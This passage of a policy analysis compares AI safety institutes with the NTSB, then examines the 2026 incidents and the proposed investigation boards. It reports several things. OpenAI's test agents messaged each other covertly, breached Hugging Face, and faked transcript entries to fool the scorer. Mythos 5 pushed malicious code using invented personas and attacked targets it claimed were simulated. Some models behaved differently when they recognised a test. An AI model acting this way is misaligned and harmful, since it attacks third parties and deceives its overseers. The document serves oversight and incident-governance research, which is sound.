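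Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to prevent this kind of closeness. A government that wants American AI companies to lead the world has a reason to dislike a finding that would delay one of their products. There is no evidence that anyone has softened a CAISI finding, and being close to the White House could even help, because an official who reports to a presidential adviser might get action much faster than the NTSB did on ADS-B In. But it would be harder for the public to find out what the official had advised.

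| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | NTSB | CSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of the science department | Part of NIST; a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law in June 2026 | Federal statute | Federal statute |
| Access | By arrangement with developers | Voluntary agreements | Legal right to enter accident sites and inspect records | Legal right to enter sites after serious releases |
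| Subpoena | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to respond | None | None | Secretary of Transportation, 90 days | Heads of the EPA and the Labor Department, 180 days |
| Publication | Publishes results on named models | Publishes some assessments | Publishes reports, recommendations and federal replies | Publishes reports and recommendations |
| Independence | Inside a ministry | Inside a department, under its secretary's direction | Independent, with Senate-confirmed members | Independent, with Senate-confirmed members |
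| Partner regulator | None for AI models in general | None for AI models in general | FAA and other transport regulators | EPA and OSHA |
| Public tracking of recommendations | None | None | Online database with a status for each | Online lists with a status for each |
| Funding | Through its department | Through NIST | Appropriation from Congress | Appropriation from Congress ($14 million in fiscal 2026) |

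The House bill would also authorize funding for the American center, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The difference between what happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board and what happened to the CSB suggests that a statute would give the center some protection.

### Testing before anyone is hurt

An institute that tests a model before release may prevent the first accident, which the NTSB can't do. It can also give the same model the same task a dozen times and see how often the model succeeds, while the NTSB has to reconstruct a crash from wreckage and recordings.

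AI institutes are at a disadvantage because their test results are predictions. When the NTSB reported that four bolts were missing from a Boeing 737-9, nobody could reply that the danger was theoretical. A developer can reply to a test result that the testers had switched off safeguards that real users face, or that real targets have defenders. A test result also has no victims whose families can keep it before a legislature, as families did with ADS-B In.

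*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also points out that tests before release check for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, and that real use can produce others. Accident investigators do learn about unexpected failures, but only after one has harmed somebody.

AI models also change much faster than aircraft. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about 11 weeks later. If an institute had sent OpenAI a recommendation on the day of the first announcement, with the NTSB's 90-day deadline for a reply, the reply would have been due on December 2, about two weeks after the newer model launched. A duty to respond designed for AI would need a deadline of days or weeks.

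### Access by agreement

The American agreements of May 2026 allow the government to test models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need these versions to measure what a model could do if a criminal got past its safeguards.

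A subpoena can produce documents and testimony, but it is poorly suited to getting this kind of access, because an unreleased model runs on the developer's computers and the developer's engineers have to prepare a special version. Willing cooperation probably gives the institutes better tests than compulsion would. OpenAI also supports the work publicly. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to strengthen public institutions that evaluate models before release.

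Voluntary access is less reliable when a company has something to hide or is in a hurry. If a developer failed to disclose a relevant study, as Boeing did in the TWA 800 investigation, an AI institute could ask again, but it could not put anyone under oath. The developer also decides which version of a model to supply and how long the testers have it.

CAISI needs no permission to test open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them. It has published assessments of Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI is freest to criticize models like these, but its recommendations about them are unlikely to achieve much. A Chinese company has little reason to follow advice from the US Commerce Department, and even a willing one couldn't change the copies people had already downloaded.

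### Findings that changed a product

Some developers have fixed problems that the institutes found. OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that the American center had discovered two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute had sent the company more than a dozen reports on safeguards against biological misuse, and some of those also led to fixes. Anthropic reported the same month that work with the two institutes had exposed ways around its safeguards, and that one of these led it to restructure the safeguards.

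These cases resemble the changes to the Otter seaplane's manual. The problems were specific, the company could fix them itself, and leaving them unfixed would have been embarrassing and dangerous. One business day is far quicker than anything in the NTSB's or the CSB's records, partly because a developer can change software on its own servers without recalling a product. But the evidence comes from companies describing their own good conduct, and they have less reason to publish accounts of advice they rejected.

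It is often impossible to tell who prompted an improvement. OpenAI says it tested GPT-6 Astra against methods of bypassing its safeguards that were found in earlier testing, but it doesn't say who found them. OpenAI separately reports that when tested with requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Government testers may have contributed to that gain, but the published figures don't separate their contribution from the company's own work.

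### The December 2026 tests

On December 1, 2026, AISI published its results for a new test called Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated computer network, that a model tries to break into. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, it had no weakness planted for the model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

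| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help. AISI saw them form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before.

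The test conditions favored the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The tests are strong evidence that both models can break into a well-designed but unmonitored network, and weaker evidence that they could break into a company with an alert security team.

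AISI said the results support OpenAI's earlier judgment that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI announced that rating for GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and delayed public access, the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at its November launch. AISI had tested a version of the newer model from November 10 to 13, before the launch, so OpenAI may have seen some results privately. On the public record, though, AISI only confirmed OpenAI's ratings.

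Confirmation is still useful because a developer under commercial pressure might be tempted to rate its product lower, and a public result from a government tester makes the lower rating harder to defend. "Critical" is a category in the company's own Preparedness Framework, which ties safety precautions to a model's capabilities. An advisory institute can therefore indirectly influence a company through commitments the company has already made, although the company can change them.

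The most direct advice that followed the tests was for others: the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately. That advice is sensible, but it has no single recipient whose response could be graded.

Zero Energy also shows how quickly an institute's tests can become outdated. It took five months to design, build and secure, and the new models solved it on first use. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer. The NTSB's metallurgists, by contrast, don't have to invent a new microscope for each new airplane model.

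### How far outsiders can count adoption

Outsiders can't calculate an adoption rate for either institute, because neither publishes a list of what it asked each developer to change and what the developer did. The American center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, but some covered unreleased models. AISI often publishes results for named models, including GPT-5.5, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes as the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations.

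Many results are also measurements, such as "This model solved the range in every completed run," which a developer can't adopt or refuse. According to NIST, the American institute planned in August 2024 to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. Such feedback is closer to a recommendation, but outsiders can't count it if it stays private.

An AI institute has good reason to keep some of its findings private, because a description of an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But it could still publish how many problems it raised with each developer in a year, how many the developer fixed, and how many fixes passed a second test. The second test would be stronger evidence than the CSB's surveys of companies.

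### The EU AI Office

The European Union has given both evaluation and enforcement to one body, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

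The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) criticizes this threshold because developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it use more computing power on each answer. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties, which are mandatory.

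The AI Office can therefore act on its own findings. If OSHA had discovered the gaps in its own rule on reactive chemicals, nobody would have needed to send it a recommendation. But OSHA might also have been slow to publish evidence of its own failure, and the AI Office could face the same temptation. If the Office accepted a developer's safety measures and they later failed, it would have to investigate a decision it took part in, which is the conflict Congress tried to remove from transport in 1974. Companies may also be less candid with an evaluator that can fine them.

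Legal authority has not solved the practical problems of supervising AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the EU's AI Act applies to systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Act divides enforcement between the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities, and an agent can blur that boundary because one company may build the model, another may build the product, and a third may deploy it. The paper also argues that supervising agents takes technical expertise and money that governments struggle to provide. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from those for general-purpose models, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

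### A hypothetical recommendation in three systems

Suppose a government tester finds a general way to get past a new model's safeguards against cyberattacks. The tester then recommends that every developer of a model with similar abilities have outside specialists attack its safeguards before release, and fix any general weakness the specialists find. This recommendation would resemble a typical NTSB one because the tester starts with one product and asks for a change across the industry.

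In the United States, CAISI would tell the developer, which would probably fix the particular weakness, as OpenAI did in 2025. The rest of the industry could ignore CAISI's request much more easily. No developer would have to reply, and CAISI has no equivalent of the FAA to send its recommendation to.

CAISSI could put the advice into technical guidance. In November 2026 it asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. It has also published practices for responding to incidents during training and testing. Developers can decline to follow such guidance, but a contract could make it binding. According to NIST, the center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI tools before agencies use them.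 A purchasing condition would apply only to companies that want to sell to the federal government.

State law would not help much either. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Sidhu and colleagues explain that most of the categories require actual harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but not when this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A weakness that a government tester found in a laboratory would fit none of these. The states could change their laws, but a bipartisan House proposal would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Congress could write the requirement into law, but the history of positive train control suggests this could take decades.

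In the United Kingdom, AISI could publish the result, tell the developer and brief ministers, but the developer would not have to respond. Britain's code of practice for advanced AI has no statutory force, as Ansari notes, so a binding requirement would need an act of Parliament. A British government with a majority can usually pass the laws it wants, so this route could be faster than the American one. If the recommendation failed, it would most likely fail inside the department. The public might never learn that a minister had rejected it, or that the institute had made it, whereas the Secretary of Transportation's refusals appear in a public database.

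**In the European Union**, the AI Office could test the model, order the developer to deal with the weakness and fine it for refusing. The office could take similar action against other developers one at a time, or add outside testing to the next version of the code of practice. But it would have no duty to respond to a finding from AISI or CAISSI. The Act lets a panel of independent scientists formally alert the office to a dangerous model, but the Commission may still decide not to act. The case could also stall if the weakness lay in a product built on the model, because a national authority might then be responsible.

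### Is aviation a good model for AI?

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues that the rules for handling incidents in civil aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens should be good templates for advanced AI. Ortega reasons that a worst-case failure in advanced AI, as in any of these fields, could kill thousands of people within months.

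Under the proposal, each developer would write a "national security case" before release, a structured argument that its system poses no unacceptable risk, with evidence for every claim. One claim might be that the system can't help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert find and exploit software weaknesses. Any later event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if it hurt no one, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then investigate, with access to the system and relevant documents.

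This definition would give test findings some of the legal consequences they now lack. If testers broke a safeguard after a model's release, that would weaken one of the developer's written claims, and the developer would have to report it. Reporting also would not have to wait until people had died.

Ortega uses the NTSB's investigations as a precedent but wants an AI agency that can require developers to make the security improvements it identifies, rather than only recommend them. Such an agency would combine the NTSB's job with part of the FAA's. The long disputes over ADS-B In and combustible dust support giving it that power. But it would then be a regulator. It would have to justify the expense of its orders and defend them in court, and developers would have more reason to be guarded with its investigators.

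The analogy's main weakness is that Ortega bases it on how much harm could occur, and two industries can be equally dangerous without being equally easy to investigate. Ortega acknowledges that researchers can't yet reliably explain why an AI system produced a particular output. That would hinder an accident board, but it might not prevent the board from doing its work. After TWA Flight 800, the NTSB could recommend inerting fuel tanks without being certain what had caused the spark. An AI investigator could likewise recommend limits on what a system can access without knowing why it misbehaved.

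Gardhouse and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty, although their subject is European law. They argue that the AI Act treats a system as a fixed product whose risks stay fairly stable after release, and that this suits agents badly. Aviation certification depends on a similar assumption. A Boeing 737 will have roughly the same design a year after it leaves the factory. An AI agent can get new tools, permissions and a different task in an afternoon, often from a company that didn't build the model. A test result may then be out of date even though the model hasn't changed, and the institute may need to send its recommendation to a company it has never dealt with.

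## The AI incidents of 2026 and the proposed investigation boards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No US government agency had the job of finding out why, as the NTSB does for plane crashes, so OpenAI investigated the breach itself and let outside researchers examine part of it. Anthropic and Britain's AISI ran their own inquiries into tests in which models had acted against real people and organizations.

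### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses on its own. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

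The design of the test helps explain the attack. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to break into by the required method. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to fool the automated scorer and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. They recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company.

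This explanation is useful because testers can act on it, for example by removing impossible tasks and closing off shared software that lets agents communicate.

### The terms of the outside investigation

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. Their terms differed from the NTSB's in almost every respect:

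| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI | The NTSB decides |
| Time | Six days on site | Usually 12 to 24 months |
| Evidence | What OpenAI supplied on request | Subpoenas and a right to inspect |
| Company's role in the report | Could remove non-public information and comment on the draft | Checks factual reports and proposes findings on the public record |
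| Remedies | Out of scope | Recommendations with a public status |

The investigators began with two days at OpenAI and about 285 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later invited them back twice and supplied more data to fill gaps. They ended with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Only OpenAI could extend their access, and their report would have been much weaker without the return visits, each of which led to substantial revisions.

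The investigators could not run the research model that had led the attack, and they also had to question whether the records were accurate. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some entries to hide their cheating from the scorer. All the examples the investigators noticed were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. NTSB investigators sometimes have to work with a flight recorder damaged in a crash, but they don't normally have to check whether the aircraft falsified its data.

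The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made errors, some of which they caught late, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The NTSB faces a milder version of this problem when the best available expert on a part works for its manufacturer.

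A public board could use another developer's model, but it might need a version with fewer safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Hugging Face first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. One cut they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. This gap is unfortunate because training is the biggest question the investigation left open.

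### Questions left to OpenAI

The agreement did not let the investigators examine how the agents' behavior had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether the company's planned fixes would prevent another one. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions. The investigators could not pursue this lead, but the NTSB could have because it sets the scope of its own investigations.

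OpenAI's own inquiry covered more ground. The company led the investigation and engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have inadvertently contributed to the agents' behavior. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the public depends largely on the company's own account of the role training played.

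According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a full investigation should look for root causes in training and ask whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address them. METR expected such work to take weeks or months. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with answers due by October 1, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A senator's letter can embarrass a company but can't by itself compel an answer.

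Anthropic agreed to broader terms after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. METR would have eight weeks to investigate, with an option to extend, and could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic wrote in September that employees could share confidential information with METR. The difference between the two agreements shows a weakness of voluntary investigations, which is that their depth depends on the company being investigated.

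Preparing for METR's review had already improved Anthropic's own search. The company disclosed three incidents on July 30, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering material for METR in August, it found transcripts that the first scan had missed, and in them a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because its model Claude apparently believed that its targets were simulated. By September it concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. The NTSB avoids this kind of reversal by leaving causes out of its preliminary reports.

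### Late discovery and late notice

An AI agent can break into a system without the system's owner noticing, whereas a plane crash is hard to miss. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not detected the intrusions before the company contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third. People may learn that an agent has targeted them only if the developer searches its own records and tells them.

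| Incident | When it happened | When the tester found it | When those affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia | June | August | September 10 |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip | July | Late September | Early October |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | By September |
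| Models in an AISI test targeted users of GitHub, a software platform | July 25–28 | July 28 | By August 4 |

*New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had sent its findings to a general government inbox. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says Philadelphia's police criticized Anthropic for a delay of about two months. But most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A rule requiring prompt notice would shorten only the delay after discovery, so it would also have to require developers to monitor their tests.

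Existing reporting laws don't reliably cover these incidents. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation, and developers don't routinely have to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

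Deciding what counts as an incident is part of the difficulty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and adopted a definition that included near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Ortega's proposal covered only incidents after deployment, so it would exclude an attack on another company by an unreleased model during a test.

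### AISI investigates its own test

On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the test within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

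AISI published its account a week later and listed its own mistakes. It had deliberately left internet access on but had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Some of its task instructions were wrong, which led the agent to conclude it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. AISI had also been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. It promised live monitoring, tighter network controls and checks that each task is solvable.

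On October 23, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the model's behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorized actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. This matches AISI's total of ten, which includes one run involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

In AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic called the original behavior severe, according to Arghire (2026) in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

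XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about why newer models behaved better. The explanation could be improved training, which would reflect well on Anthropic, or that the models recognized that they were being tested.

Anthropic's September study of its other incidents had the same difficulty. In one simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But the newer models acted this way only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the results can't show how they would treat a target they believed was real.

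AISI designed the test, ran it, caught the problem and investigated it. Congress made the NTSB independent to avoid a similar arrangement. AISI's list of mistakes is good evidence that an organization can investigate itself honestly. Still, its August report doesn't explain why nobody reconsidered internet access sooner, and the October study is mostly about the model. An outside investigator would probably have asked more about AISI's management.

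AISI planned to have METR review the incident independently, and in August the two were still working out the scope. METR would then be the outside investigator for OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, and would need the continued cooperation of all three.

Each organization also investigated only its own case. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta, where a model with accidental internet access had exploited a weakness at another company. The technical failures differed, but Martin told Scientific American that all the incidents involved a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." A board could make the same comparison using the organizations' internal records.

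Anthropic later kept its latest model out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring, a reasonable precaution after AISI's containment failed. The episode also shows that a developer can withdraw access soon after an institute publishes an embarrassing finding about one of its models.

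### Three boards proposed in Congress

In September, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Johnson describes its main provisions:

- The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than three could belong to one party.
- The board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure.
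- It would also study near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight.
- It could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts.
- It would work separately from regulators' enforcement and would not assign legal fault or liability.

The bill follows the NTSB's design closely. With its own staff and subpoena power, the board could have chosen which questions to ask about the Hugging Face breach and taken as long as it needed. But the board's jurisdiction may be too narrow. Hugging Face is a private company, and unless its platform qualifies as critical infrastructure, the board might have had no authority to investigate the year's best-known incident. The near-miss provision might not help either, because the attack succeeded.

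Johnson does not mention a duty for companies to answer the board's recommendations or a system for tracking them. Without these, a developer could ignore the board, as Didion Milling ignored the CSB for years. The board could point out gaps in federal oversight, but there would be no regulator like the FAA to turn its findings into rules for AI models.

*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties proposed such a board in November. The proposal came amid a series of technology outages, as lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the government's own AI agents. Bipartisan support should improve the bill's chances of passing. A board established by law would also be harder to disband than the Cyber Safety Review Board was.

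Senator Mark Warner's July proposal would place an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. The Commerce Secretary would set it up within 90 days (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). The Secretary, NIST's director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would help choose its members. Appointing members this way would be quicker than waiting for Senate confirmations, but NIST also houses the US testing institute. If that institute had an accident like AISI's, the board would be investigating another part of its own agency.

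None of the three proposals had become law by early December, and any bill still pending when the new Congress begins in January will lapse.

Other bills focus on binding duties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to report serious incidents and be able to shut down or suspend their most advanced models. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day, according to a Politico report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors. A penalty that large could force a company to act, but it might also make it less candid.

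In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety. The caucus plans to gather developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after an incident, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). These briefings could keep Congress interested in an incident when there are no victims' families to press for action.

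### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI policy research organization, published its brief on September 18. It proposes changes to reporting rules in the EU and American states, and most of them address problems visible in the 2026 incidents:

| Recommendation | Related problem in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Only a maintainer's caution stopped the malicious code in AISI's test |
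| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face and AISI incidents both happened during evaluations |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could study |
| Make it easier to attribute agents' actions | Mythos 5 used invented identities |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Most of the transcripts from OpenAI had small gaps |
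| Test "safe harbor" arrangements for early, candid reports | OpenAI and Anthropic took weeks or months to find and report some incidents |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation |

The last recommendation goes further than US transport law, which requires a response but allows a refusal. Under GovAI's proposal, a developer would have to plan a remedy, and someone would check whether it had made the changes. That would also let outsiders count the fixes developers completed. The recommendations have no legal force unless legislators or regulators adopt them.

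### The White House process and the October practices

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during tests in May and August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but it had failed to load. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that it then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting such incidents to the government.

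The next day, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the definition is much broader than California's threshold. It excludes cases in which an attacker's instructions were the main cause. The practices treat near misses separately and provide channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

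Developers following the practices would also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. Better logs would help with the faked entries and gaps that METR and Redwood encountered. But the developer would still run the investigation and could decline to follow the practices. Reports to three agencies would help the government see patterns across companies, although the public would benefit only if the agencies published what they learned.

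### Objections to a new board

At a House hearing on December 2, Republicans and industry groups argued that the government should first use existing laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, said that people had designed the test environments, supplied the credentials and supervised the runs, and the law could hold them responsible if they were careless. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) notes a difficulty with one of those laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It requires specific intent to access a computer without authorization, and in many of these incidents no person had asked the agent to hack anything.

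Chilson is right that human decisions caused much of the trouble, but that is also a reason to investigate who made those decisions and what they knew. A prosecutor or the Federal Trade Commission could do so if they suspected a violation, while a safety board could also examine a test that was legal but badly designed.

Secrecy is a harder problem because a candid report might reveal when engineers discovered a failure and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use those details. Legal protection like the NTSB's wouldn't fully solve this, because litigants can still use the NTSB's factual reports. GovAI's safe harbor might need to protect some facts too, which could make it harder for victims to prove their case.

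Trade secrets and unfixed security flaws are easier to handle, since investigators can see material without publishing it. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but kept control over what they could publish. A public board could decide for itself what to publish, after hearing the company's objections.

At the hearing, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed by then. The same concern applies to investigations. METR and Redwood published their findings 44 days after the period they studied, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra eight days later. A typical NTSB investigation takes much longer than 44 days.

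A board could reduce the delay by publishing urgent recommendations early, as the NTSB did after the Potomac collision. Some findings also stay useful longer than others. The rate at which Mythos 5 attacks a simulated target may have little practical use once Anthropic has replaced the model, but tests of the next model will still need a solvable task and someone watching.
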